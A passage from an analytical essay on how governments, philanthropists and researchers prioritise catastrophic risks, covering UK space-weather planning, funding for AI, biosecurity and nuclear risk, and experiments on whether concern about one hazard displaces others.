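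Part of the problem was that British planners focused on influenza. The 2017 register treated other new infectious diseases as a separate and much smaller danger, projecting up to 100 deaths from one of them, far fewer than Covid-19 caused. Ranking pandemics highly was of limited use if planners prepared for the wrong disease. Some preparations for influenza could help against another virus, though not a stockpile of influenza drugs. Officials who expected at most 100 deaths from a new disease also had little reason to plan for closing schools or testing millions of people.

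The committee also blamed secrecy, because the local officials, voluntary groups and businesses that would have to respond first in an emergency struggled to get the information they needed. Ministers had weak incentives to spend money in advance, even though prevention costs much less than response. These faults would make a warning about any hazard less useful, even if officials had ranked it accurately.

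Space weather is a different case, because no disaster has yet tested the plans for it. It has been on the register since 2011. In 2014 the Met Office opened a 24-hour forecasting centre, which has a good reputation abroad. The government has since committed money to a European satellite due for launch in 2031. Listing the risk may have encouraged this work, though nobody can say how much of it would have happened anyway.

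Forecasting of geomagnetic storms has advanced further than the plans for using the forecasts. The centre can warn of a storm between 18 hours and four days ahead, but it can judge the storm's strength accurately only about half an hour before it arrives. That would leave operators very little time to decide what to switch off, so they need to agree their response in advance.

The National Audit Office found that many had not. The government's 2021 strategy made 12 commitments, but the government set no target for how well the country should withstand a storm and did not decide how much damage it would accept. When the energy department, which coordinated the work until 2025, asked other departments for their response plans, it received few replies. Senior officials often missed its meetings, and some departments were unsure what they were responsible for. Several blamed competing priorities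 or a lack of staff, which are the reasons departments tend to give when other work takes up officials' time.

By March 2026, officials had held discussion exercises but no full simulation with local emergency services. They had not decided what to ask households or businesses to do before or during a storm, and had not prepared messages for them. The science and technology department formally took over coordination in December 2025 and asked for new plans two months later.

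The electricity and aviation industries had the most developed plans. The Met Office had worked with electricity companies to design forecasts for their needs. An operator who receives a warning can shut down vulnerable transformers before the storm damages them. Elsewhere, some users still found the forecasts too technical to interpret.

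## What is spent on each hazard

Surveys and risk registers show how serious people think a hazard is, but not how much they pay to reduce it. The table below gives yearly spending on four hazards, broken down by source of funding. The AI figures are recent, while some of the others are more than ten years old. A dash means the estimates do not list that source separately.

| Hazard | Philanthropy | Governments | Companies | All sources |
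|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | About $450 million (2025); $1.3–1.5 billion planned (2026) | $100–200 million (2025) | $400–700 million (2025) | $1.0–1.45 billion (2025) |
| Biosecurity | One funder: $65 million (2025), over $150 million (part of 2026) | About $5 billion, US only (2012) | – | About $1 billion, adjusted for quality (older estimate) |
| Nuclear risk | About $30 million (2024) | – | – | $1–10 billion, adjusted for quality (older estimate) |
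| Climate change | Hundreds of millions, US only (2014) | – | – | Hundreds of billions (older estimate) |

Climate change gets at least ten times as much money as any of the other three hazards, and philanthropists give about 15 times as much to work on AI risk as on nuclear weapons. Both differences are probably too large to be due to errors in the figures. For comparison, NASA was spending $142.7 million a year on defence against asteroids, according to Axios' *Who's really spending longtermist billions* (2022).

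### Where the figures come from

Coefficient Giving provided more than three-quarters of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million in commitments that year to AI safety and security and to building the field. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists over $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $30 to $40 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances. A few smaller funds bring the total to about $450 million.

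Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Longview's published total for AI rose by $177 million in the first half of the year, and Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to donate up to $100 million. The top of the range in the table assumes that Longview keeps up its pace until December. The range leaves out the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and plans to give away $1 billion in 2026. The foundation's causes also include life sciences and the economic effects of AI, and it is debatable whether its gifts are philanthropy or company money.

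All these totals contain some double counting, because funders give to one another. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, gets money from both Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. A commitment can also cover several years of spending. Coefficient Giving's staff, for example, recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The totals also depend on which category is counted. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a figure of $157 million for technical AI safety alone, less than half of the $351 million.

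The figures for companies and governments are the weakest in the AI row. They come from a wiki page, *Safety Spending at Scale*, which puts all philanthropy for AI safety in 2025 at $150 to $250 million. Coefficient Giving alone reports more than that, so the page's other estimates may be just as far off. The table's all-sources total for AI uses the higher philanthropic figure, plus the wiki's estimate of $50 to $100 million for universities. Company spending is also hard to define. The wiki includes training in which people rate a model's answers, but companies would pay for much of that anyway because it makes their products more pleasant to use.

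The American government's $5 billion for biosecurity is five times the "all sources" figure. 80,000 Hours adjusted the lower figure for how well the money is spent, while the $5 billion has no such adjustment. Quoting either figure without saying which it is can make biosecurity look five times as neglected, or as well funded, as the other figure would. 80,000 Hours also made the all-sources estimates for nuclear risk and climate change. They date from when it still put spending on AI risk at tens of millions of dollars a year, so they are some years out of date.

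The figure of "perhaps only" $30 million for nuclear philanthropy comes from *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024), an informal summary of more than 25 conversations with mostly senior people who work on catastrophic risk. Neither this figure nor the estimate of $1 to $10 billion includes what governments spend on the weapons themselves.

### How Open Philanthropy compared the hazards

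Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, began as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Before it gave large sums to reduce catastrophic risks, its staff did "shallow investigations", brief studies to decide whether a hazard deserved a closer look. They asked how likely and how harmful the hazard was, who already worked on it, and what more money could do.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013), NASA said it had found all the near-Earth asteroids as large as the one that probably killed the dinosaurs, and 93% of those wider than a kilometre. The remaining risk was about 91 expected deaths a year.

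A private foundation sought $450 million for a space telescope to look for smaller asteroids. Even if the telescope had removed all the remaining risk for 30 years, it would have averted about 2,700 expected deaths at roughly $165,000 each, not counting the cost of deflecting an asteroid. This simple calculation leaves out future generations, but it helps explain why the staff looked elsewhere.

The following year, Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, compared the hazards in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger 2014) by importance, tractability and "crowdedness", the opposite of neglectedness. He thought that catastrophic risks as a group were important and uncrowded but did badly on tractability, because humanity has little practice in preventing them and a donor would struggle to know whether a grant had helped.

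Berger ranked natural hazards below human-made ones, partly because humanity has survived the natural ones for so long. He also dismissed the idea that antibiotic resistance threatens civilisation, because people lived without antibiotics until about 1940.

Berger thought the chance of a volcanic eruption large enough to cause major crop failures might be as high as 1% per century, compared with about 1 in 100,000 for a possible global catastrophe from an undiscovered asteroid. Donors gave almost nothing to work on volcanoes. The size of the risk and the lack of funding were reasons to spend more, but nobody could prevent an eruption, and scientists had only a limited ability to predict one. The small budget may therefore have reflected a lack of useful work to fund.

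Berger's three leading candidates were, in order, biosecurity, research on geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and how to govern it, and AI. He considered nuclear weapons about as dangerous as these, but other philanthropists already gave tens of millions of dollars a year to nuclear security. They gave hundreds of millions to work on climate change. He knew of no other catastrophic risk that received $10 million or more a year.

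AI came third because Berger was inclined to defer to most AI researchers, who did not see powerful autonomous systems as a serious danger. He expected any spending on it to be lower than on the other two. His colleague Holden Karnofsky disagreed in a note in the same post, arguing that the stakes justified work on AI even if that work had a fairly low chance of making a difference, and that the lack of existing work did not seem to come from justified confidence that none was needed.

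### The 2015 ranking

Open Philanthropy (2015) then published a fuller ranking, with a spreadsheet that rated each hazard by its risk and by the opportunities left for a donor. The table shows eight of the entries.

| Hazard | Risk | Opportunities for a donor | Priority (1 is highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | High | Relatively strong | 1 |
| AI | High | Highly uncertain | 2 |
| Geoengineering | Medium-high | Possibly very strong | 2 |
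| Geomagnetic storms | Medium-low | Relatively strong | 2 |
| Nuclear weapons | Medium-high | Few suitable ones left | 3 |
| Climate change | Medium-high | Few suitable ones left | 4 |
| Large volcanic eruptions | Low | Few suitable ones left | 4 |
| Near-Earth asteroids | Low | Moderate | 5 |

Geomagnetic storms ranked above nuclear weapons even though the staff thought the storms were less dangerous. A donor who judges causes by what an additional dollar would achieve should expect this. Storms were also a cheap priority, because the plan was to find out how much damage a severe one would do before funding any protection. Experts disagreed widely about that damage. One consultant feared a global blackout lasting years, while another analysis suggested that about a tenth of Americans might lose power for between two weeks and two years.

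The ratings are words rather than probabilities, so another reader could rank the same hazards differently without contradicting the evidence. The staff also chose partly on practical grounds. They put biosecurity first because they were fairly sure useful work remained, and because the field was complicated enough to need a full-time specialist. Some measures would help against both natural and engineered pandemics, so a donor could see some benefit within a few years.

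AI moved up Open Philanthropy's list of priorities after the Future of Life Institute held a conference in early 2015. An open letter that followed persuaded Open Philanthropy's staff that many experts thought research on the risks was worthwhile. Elon Musk then promised $10 million for such research, and the staff were no longer sure how much room was left for another donor. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved a $10 million grant for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. It made the decision 12 days after first discussing the idea.

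### What it has granted since

In its first years of work on AI, Coefficient Giving found that a shortage of skilled people and clear ideas limited what money could achieve. It mostly funded training and young research centres. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows, and MATS now trains about 100 people at a time. In 2015 the field could not yet have used $351 million well, even though AI budgets alone could have made the problem look badly neglected.

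By 2025 that had changed. More capable AI models had made safety experiments easier, and Coefficient Giving thought that money and talent had become the main limits. Berger writes that he was at first sceptical of his colleagues' view of AI risk, but that the people who expected rapid progress had since predicted more accurately than he had. Coefficient Giving gives the same reason for its growth in 2026, and adds that it wants to prepare organisations to use the new donations it expects from others.

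Coefficient Giving's spending on AI rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. It has approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025. *Request for Proposals Biosecurity* forecast over $100 million for 2026, and the total had passed $150 million by the time the funder described its growth later that year.

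Coefficient Giving spent $5.60 on AI for each dollar on biosecurity in 2024, and $5.40 in 2025. Both budgets roughly doubled, so neither grew at the other's expense in those years. Together they made up about two-fifths of the more than $1 billion Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. Its giving to global health and farm animal welfare is also growing. In *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), which describes a commitment involving Coefficient Giving, GiveWell expects its own grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million.

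The Survival and Flourishing Fund favours AI even more heavily. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which covers the 89 organisations the fund recommended for funding, 86% of the money went to AI, about 12 times the 7% that went to biological risks.

Whether either split is right depends on the risk estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, spending should be proportional to weight. If both problems are equally tractable, the estimates from Toby Ord and from the forecasting tournament's specialists both imply spending 3 dollars on AI for each dollar on engineered pathogens, while the superforecasters' extinction estimates imply 38 to one. But the rule applies to everyone's combined spending, and governments already spend far more on biosecurity than on AI safety, so a private donor who accepted the 3-to-1 ratio could reasonably give nearly everything to AI.

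In principle, Coefficient Giving tries to make the last dollar in each area do about the same amount of good. Its chief executive says that this has become less central as nearly every budget has grown, though the organisation still faces some choices in which one fund's gain is another's loss. Staff time is scarcer than money. Finding a new organisation to fund takes much more work per dollar than renewing an old grant, and the same grantmakers do both. If Coefficient Giving took on a new hazard, its AI work would probably lose staff hours before it lost money.

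Coefficient Giving's money may also affect what other experts do. The Wikipedia article on the funder cites critics who say that its large grants have absorbed many of the experienced researchers in biosecurity and focused them on extremely unlikely disasters. If they are right, the money has displaced work on ordinary outbreaks within the field. Judging the complaint would require knowing what those researchers would have studied otherwise, which grant totals don't show.

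### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on helping people make the arrival of advanced AI go well, because it thought such systems might be only a few years away. It had previously promoted careers working on a wider range of problems, including pandemics and nuclear war.

The decision is a more plausible example of work on one hazard displacing work on others than anything in Coefficient Giving's budget. A funder whose income doubles can give more to everything, but a small organisation that spends more of its staff's time on AI has less time to write about or advise on anything else. The people it advises are scarce too, and a talented graduate who goes into AI safety usually cannot also work on nuclear policy.

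The other hazards may have lost less than it seems. In 2026, Coefficient Giving was still sending people who wanted to work on biosecurity to the 80,000 Hours job board. Some of the graduates would have chosen AI whatever 80,000 Hours advised, because the subject was getting so much attention. To measure the effect of the advice, a researcher would need to compare the careers of people it advised before and after the change, and allow for the wider growth of interest in AI.

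### The decline of nuclear philanthropy

Open Philanthropy stayed away from nuclear weapons in 2014 because the field was crowded, but that crowding has largely gone, at least among private donors. Several large funders have left, including the MacArthur Foundation, which had long been one of the main private supporters of nuclear policy work. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* reports that by early 2024 all philanthropy for nuclear security came to about $30 million. Almost none of it came from donors connected to effective altruism.

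Berger's "tens of millions" and this $30 million are too imprecise to show how large the fall was. If philanthropists gave $60 million in 2014, their support has halved, but if they gave $35 million, it has hardly changed, though inflation would still have reduced what it could buy.

Private donations for AI safety grew enormously over the same period. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the large AI safety funders other than the OpenAI Foundation have been in the field for a long time, and the fame of AI had not yet brought in much money from donors new to the field. The growth therefore came mainly from people who were already funding AI work, which suggests that the money was not diverted from nuclear risk.

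Money that leaves nuclear security does not necessarily go to work on another catastrophic risk. A foundation that closes its nuclear programme can spend the money on schools or the arts instead. To tell whether a donor moved its money from nuclear security to AI, a researcher would compare its grants before and after it left the nuclear field and check whether its trustees gave AI as a reason.

A shared cause can also move two budgets in opposite directions. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to work on catastrophic risks, collapsed in 2022. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* reports that donors had less money afterwards, while opportunities in AI safety multiplied. If donations for AI safety recovered sooner than those for other risks, a graph of the two would look as if AI safety had taken money from the others, even though the collapse had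 caused both to fall.

The shift towards AI is easier to see in staffing than in funding. The same post attributes the growth of the AI safety workforce partly to newcomers and partly to existing groups that changed direction. Rethink Priorities, for example, a research organisation that studies many causes, had started a think tank on AI policy. The post's author guessed that AI accounted for at least 60% of the effective altruism movement's resources for catastrophic risks, and said that even specialists in biological risk were concentrating on how AI might affect it.

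A reader asked why Open Philanthropy did not double the money for nuclear security. The author replied that AI and engineered pandemics were probably still more pressing, and that small grants in an unfamiliar field would use up staff time that could go into larger grants elsewhere. The money itself would be easy to find, since another $30 million is about 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026.

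### How researchers divide their effort

Academic publications give another measure of effort. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, searched a large open database and found 3,437 documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They grouped the documents by their number of shared references, assuming that authors who cite the same works are probably studying similar things. Ten groups remained after they removed irrelevant ones, such as medical papers that used "existential risk" in another sense.

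The number of documents grew from around 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Jehn and colleagues found that AI had the most papers, followed closely by climate change. Pandemics, governance, and food security after a catastrophe each had a cluster, but nuclear war did not, even though scientists have studied it for about as long as human-caused climate change.

The review measures how much a hazard interests people who describe their subject as catastrophic risk. They are a much smaller group than everyone whose work bears on the hazard, so the review does not show that few people study nuclear war. The search found only papers that used one of the two phrases, and a physicist who models smoke from burning cities, or a political scientist who writes about deterrence, may never use either. Some nuclear papers probably ended up in other clusters, such as the one on food security.

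A few authors also have a large influence on the counts. A small group wrote most of the papers on food security, a cluster that began only in 2015. If two or three of them changed subject, the cluster might shrink noticeably even if nothing else in the field changed. Authors in the United States and Britain wrote about 60% of the publications, so the priorities of a few institutions there also affect the totals.

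The review contains one possible case of displacement. In 2020 the number of new documents fell, although scientific publishing as a whole did not. The number of papers on pandemics rose, while the number in every other cluster fell or stayed the same. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers who had studied other catastrophes turned to Covid-19, and that some did so outside academia, where their work would not appear in the database. An earlier study of the life sciences found the same pattern.

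This is better evidence than one budget that happens to overtake another, because the timing fits a sudden event and the same pattern appeared in a separate field. It is still indirect, because the review counted documents and did not follow individual authors from one subject to another. With so few papers a year, a handful of delayed projects could account for part of the dip. Total output was growing again by 2023, so the interruption seems to have been short.

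### Spending compared with risk

A simple test of neglect is to divide spending on a hazard by its estimated risk. The table shows yearly philanthropic spending per percentage point of risk, using $30 million a year for nuclear weapons and $450 million for AI. The probabilities come from Ord and the forecasting tournament, and a catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

| Estimate | Nuclear risk | Nuclear spending per point | AI risk | AI spending per point |
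|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 0.1% | $300 million | 10% | $45 million |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.074% | $405 million | 0.38% | $1.18 billion |
| Specialists, extinction | 0.55% | $55 million | 3% | $150 million |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 4% | $7.5 million | 2.13% | $211 million |
| Specialists, catastrophe | 8% | $3.8 million | 12% | $38 million |

Every row of the table uses the same budgets, so the ratios differ only because the risk estimates do. On Ord's estimates, nuclear weapons get nearly seven times as much money as AI for the same amount of risk, so AI looks more neglected. On both sets of extinction estimates from the tournament, AI gets almost three times as much as nuclear weapons for the same amount of risk. On the superforecasters' estimates for catastrophes that leave survivors, it gets 28 times as much.

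The estimates in the table are all fairly moderate. In the comments on *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, Ord explained that his estimate for nuclear war gave about equal weight to direct extinction and the collapse of civilisation. Another commenter calculated that this implied a yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war of about 5 in a million. The commenter's own estimate was about 6 in a trillion, lower by a factor of 843,000. Dividing the $30 million by the risk over a century gives $600 million per percentage point using Ord's implied estimate, and about $500 trillion using the commenter's.

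Changing which spending is counted can also reverse the result. If money from every source counts, nuclear risk gets $1 to $10 billion a year, and AI gets $1.0 to $1.45 billion. On the superforecasters' estimates, nuclear weapons then receive between 4 and 50 times as much as AI per percentage point of extinction risk, whereas with philanthropic money alone they received about a third as much. A donor who thinks governments spend their nuclear budgets well should count money from every source, but one who thinks governments neglect the work that independent experts do, such as criticising official policy, has a reason to count only philanthropic money.

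Every gap between nuclear weapons and AI in the table is smaller than the 100-fold difference that 80,000 Hours looks for before it confidently prefers one problem to another.

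## Experiments on how people divide concern and money among risks

Spending records rarely show whether spending on one hazard reduced spending on another, because so much else changes at the same time. Experiments can, because researchers choose at random who hears about a hazard. If the answers of those who hear about it differ from the answers of those who don't by more than chance would explain, what they heard caused the difference. But most of these experiments measure how concerned people say they are, and few ask anyone to divide money among hazards.

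### Two predictions about a new worry

The affect generalization hypothesis, a rival to the finite pool of worry, holds that a new threat makes people more anxious about old ones instead of less. *Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van Lange, 2023) describes both hypotheses and traces the evidence for affect generalization to the psychologists Johnson and Tversky, who found in 1983 that a higher perceived risk from one threat could carry over to others.

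Rinscheid and Koos (2023), in *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans’ willingness to support climate measures*, describe two ways concern about one threat could spread to another. People may mistake the anxiety that one threat causes for anxiety about another, or thinking about one threat may remind them of an associated one. If concern spreads through association, it should spread most between threats that people see as similar, and might not reach an unrelated hazard.

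Both hypotheses could be partly right. A new worry might use up some of a person's concern and also make the world seem more dangerous, and the two effects could cancel out. An experiment that finds no average change therefore doesn't refute either mechanism, though it limits how large the net effect can be.

The early experimental support for the finite pool came from a study of only 14 farmers. In 2004 Hansen and colleagues gave some of them a forecast of a very dry spring and gave the others climate information about past seasons. According to Ekinci and Van Lange, the farmers who saw the forecast worried more about the climate and less about other risks, such as political uncertainty. With seven people in each group, a study can reliably detect only a difference of about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a survey answer.

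### Tests with a pandemic and a war

Ekinci and Van Lange ran two experiments in May 2021 and preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. In the first, 402 British adults read about either the threat of Covid-19 or the history of doors. They then reported how anxious they felt, and the researchers measured their environmental behaviour and intentions, and which social issues they wanted to read about. The second experiment measured willingness to help refugees instead.

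The Covid-19 text made people more anxious, but it didn't change their behaviour or intentions towards the environment or refugees. People who felt closer to the pandemic tended to do slightly more for both causes, as affect generalization predicts, but this finding was exploratory and correlational.

The timing makes this a weak test of the finite pool of worry. By May 2021 the people who read about doors had also lived through more than a year of the pandemic, so Covid-19 may already have reduced their worry about other risks as much as it was going to. A hazard that most people have never thought about might have a larger effect.

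Rinscheid and Koos used a larger sample and more extreme scenarios. In April 2022 they asked 5,438 people in Germany to imagine the coming autumn. One group imagined that the war in Ukraine had worsened, Russia had cut off raw materials and prices had risen drastically. Another imagined a dangerous new variant of Covid-19 and severe restrictions on personal freedom. A third imagined both, and a fourth imagined that the war was over and the pandemic mostly contained. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they were to pay more and to give up freedoms to limit climate change.

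People who imagined both the pandemic and the war were more willing to act on climate change than people who imagined neither. Their willingness to pay was 0.13 points higher and their willingness to give up freedoms 0.22 points higher. The pandemic alone raised the two ratings by 0.13 and 0.15 points, while the war had no significant effect. All these effects are small, at most about an eighth of a standard deviation. They do not fit the idea that worry is a fixed quantity, which predicts that two crises would reduce willingness more than one.

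The results are evidence against the finite pool of worry, but they are less clear evidence that concern spreads from one risk to another. The researchers measured willingness to accept climate measures, not worry. Imagining a winter of pandemic restrictions may have made limits on driving seem normal without making anyone more afraid of climate change. But the pandemic's effect on willingness to give up freedoms was strongest among people already concerned about the climate, which fits the idea that one concern strengthens another. The effect was also stronger among those who trusted the government, which fits either explanation.

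Rinscheid and Koos suggest that a crisis may draw people's attention away from other risks without making them less concerned about those risks. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) drew the same distinction in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, using surveys and media data collected during the pandemic. The distinction matters for funding because a minister can remain worried about a hazard and still not make time for it.

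### Warnings about AI

The best-known experiments on AI tested critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people.

The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a company that recruits paid survey participants, and nobody took part twice.

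Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on one topic: existential risks from AI, its immediate risks, or its benefits. The fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

The main outcomes were three ratings. Capability was how likely participants thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. Likelihood was the chance that the problem would happen within ten years, and impact was how significant it would be if it did. The researchers added likelihood and impact after the first experiment because they realised that the capability question might mix the two together.

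The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed each rating. The figures in brackets are P-values, the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. They are adjusted because testing many hypotheses will turn up some differences by chance, and Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
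| Capability for existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability for existential harm, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability for immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability for immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

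The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, and they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harm. Six of the seven estimates of their effect on that concern are positive, although several come from the same people and only one is statistically significant after adjustment. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

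The one negative estimate deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted P-value just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Reading about the end of humanity may make job losses seem less significant by comparison, even to people who still think the losses are likely.

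The third experiment was larger and did not repeat this result. It also asked each person about every harm on the list, whereas the second had asked about one harm of each type, chosen at random. The reported P-value implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect on perceived impact, so a large fall in concern is unlikely but a small one is still possible. The unweighted average of the two experiments' estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

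Five headlines are also far less exposure than months of news coverage. Participants only rated AI's harms, whereas the critics' complaint is partly about where money and official effort go. In the earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also invited people to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but someone could sign it out of concern about bias, extinction or both.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious than the critics or their opponents. It treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was also cautious, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness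 to present problems".

The experiment is hard to apply to a longer list of catastrophes, mainly because both worries were about AI. A headline about machines escaping human control gives readers a reason to distrust AI in general, including the software that screens their job applications, while a headline about an alien probe does not. Hoes and Gilardi did ask how important other societal issues were, which comes closer to testing whether concern about one problem displaces concern about an unrelated one, but their analysis of distraction covers only the three ratings of AI.

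### Telling people that one problem should wait

In an experiment from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, Ecker, Butler and colleagues (2020) had some participants read an opinion article arguing that climate change would have to wait while governments revived the economy. Reading the article lowered support for measures to limit climate change.

Because the article told readers which problem to put first, this result shows that persuasion can cause displacement, but not that worry is limited. If a government announced a programme to watch for a new hazard, the announcement alone would probably have little effect on support for AI safety. It might have more if the government also said that the new hazard was more urgent.

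Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. Lindahl and co-authors (2026) asked people in Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Poland and Sweden to judge identical policies, presented as a way either to limit climate change or to secure energy supplies. The presentation made no difference on average, but the climate version raised support among people who considered climate change the most important crisis and lowered it among people who put problems such as the economy or immigration first.

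That experiment varied the reason for a policy and did not add a new threat, so it does not directly test displacement. But it suggests that the other experiments could miss an effect by comparing group averages. If news of a speculative hazard made some people take all catastrophes more seriously and others dismiss the whole subject, the averages might not change.

### Dividing a budget among three disasters

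Someone can be very concerned about every hazard on a list, but money spent on one hazard can't be spent on another. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked each participant to act as the director of an organisation that works to prevent extinction, and to divide an imaginary $100 million among three possible disasters. Participants knew how likely each disaster was and how much that chance would fall if they spent the whole budget on it. Their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the three happened.

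Humanity survives only if it avoids all three disasters, so the chances of survival multiply. Let *s* be the current chance of surviving one disaster, *a* the amount by which the whole budget would raise that chance, and *v* the share of the budget that goes to it. The overall chance of survival is the product, across the three disasters, of

*s* + *a* × *v*

A little more money for one disaster raises this product in proportion to *a* ÷ (*s* + *a* × *v*). The best plan starts with the disaster that has the lowest ratio of *s* to *a*. Its ratio rises as money goes in, and when it reaches the next lowest ratio, the director should fund both disasters and keep their ratios equal, adding further disasters in the same way until the money runs out.

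Other things being equal, more money should go to the disaster that people are less likely to survive. Suppose the chances of surviving two disasters are 4% and 40%. Raising the first to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both, while doubling the second to 80% gives only 3.2%.

Splitting a budget evenly among risks can be worse than splitting it unevenly. Suppose the chances of surviving three disasters are 20%, 30% and 50%, and the whole budget would raise any one of these chances by 40 percentage points.

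| Division of the $100 million | First disaster | Second disaster | Third disaster | Chance of surviving all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 20% | 30% | 50% | 3.0% |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 43.3% | 63.3% | 9.1% |
| Everything on the first | 60% | 30% | 50% | 9.0% |
| $62.5 million, $37.5 million and nothing | 45% | 45% | 50% | 10.1% |

In the first experiment, in November 2023, 783 Americans completed the task and passed an attention check, each dividing six budgets. They correctly gave more to disasters where money would achieve more, but gave too little to the disasters they were least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the choices and found that participants gave the chance of survival about a quarter of the weight needed for the best results, and the effect of money about four-fifths.

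The allocations were also too even. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is 0 if all the money goes to one disaster and about 1.10 if each gets a third. The best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. Some of this gap may arise because the researchers describe the bias in allocations averaged across participants. If half the participants gave everything to one disaster and half gave everything to another, the average would be an even split between the two that nobody had chosen.

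Misunderstanding the goal doesn't explain the participants' errors. If they had added up the chances of survival instead of multiplying them, they would have put all the money toward the disaster where it achieved the most, and they didn't.

In January 2024 the researchers tried two clearer versions of the instructions with new participants. One version, which 797 people completed successfully, gave the chances of avoiding each disaster instead of the chances that it would happen. The other, which 492 completed successfully, also gave the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance of survival, which removed most of the arithmetic. Neither version improved the allocations, and 59% of the people who saw the factors failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions.

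Elga and colleagues conclude that it may be a mistake to show decision-makers a list of projects with how much each would reduce risk. They suggest showing several complete budgets instead, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, so that the decision-maker only has to pick the best one. Martin and Pindyck, in their analysis of large projects, also ended up comparing whole sets of projects, but for a different reason. The suggestion is sensible, but these experiments did not test whether people choose better that way.

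When Elga posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that the disasters in the post's example were far too likely. The three disasters had chances of 98%, 91% and 57%, which left humanity less than a 0.1% chance of surviving them all. If every risk is at most about 10%, multiplying the chances of survival gives nearly the same answer as adding up the reductions in risk. A funder who ignored diminishing returns could then choose the project that reduced risk most per dollar.

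Elga mostly agreed. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small improvement in the first raises the overall chance of survival by 10% more than an equal improvement in the second. If the first chance is 80%, the difference is about 24%. With Ord's figures for existential catastrophe, 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war, a small reduction in the AI risk would be worth about 11% more than an equal reduction in the nuclear risk, but the uncertainty about what the money would achieve is much larger than that.

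The objection weakens the claim that people seriously underfund the worst real risks, but participants still had trouble with a problem in which they knew every number, and real funders know much less. However, members of the public are not professional grantmakers, and the researchers want to see the work repeated with policymakers. The researchers also assumed that each extra dollar reduces a risk by the same amount. If returns diminish, as they usually do, a fairly even split is less of a mistake.

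*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* reports a more recent experiment with real earnings and smaller risks. Participants played 100 rounds in which the chance of "extinction" was 2.5%, 5% or 10%, and they could invest to reduce that chance. Extinction cost them their accumulated bonus money and any chance to earn more. Even at 2.5% a round, someone who never invested would have about an 8% chance of lasting all 100 rounds. As the title indicates, people invested poorly here too, so such errors are not limited to imaginary budgets or near-certain disasters.

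If real funders, like these participants, tend towards even splits, a minor hazard added to their list would get more than it deserves, as the fourth hazard did under the equal split in the earlier example. But Elga and colleagues always offered three disasters, so they didn't measure what happens when a fourth is added.

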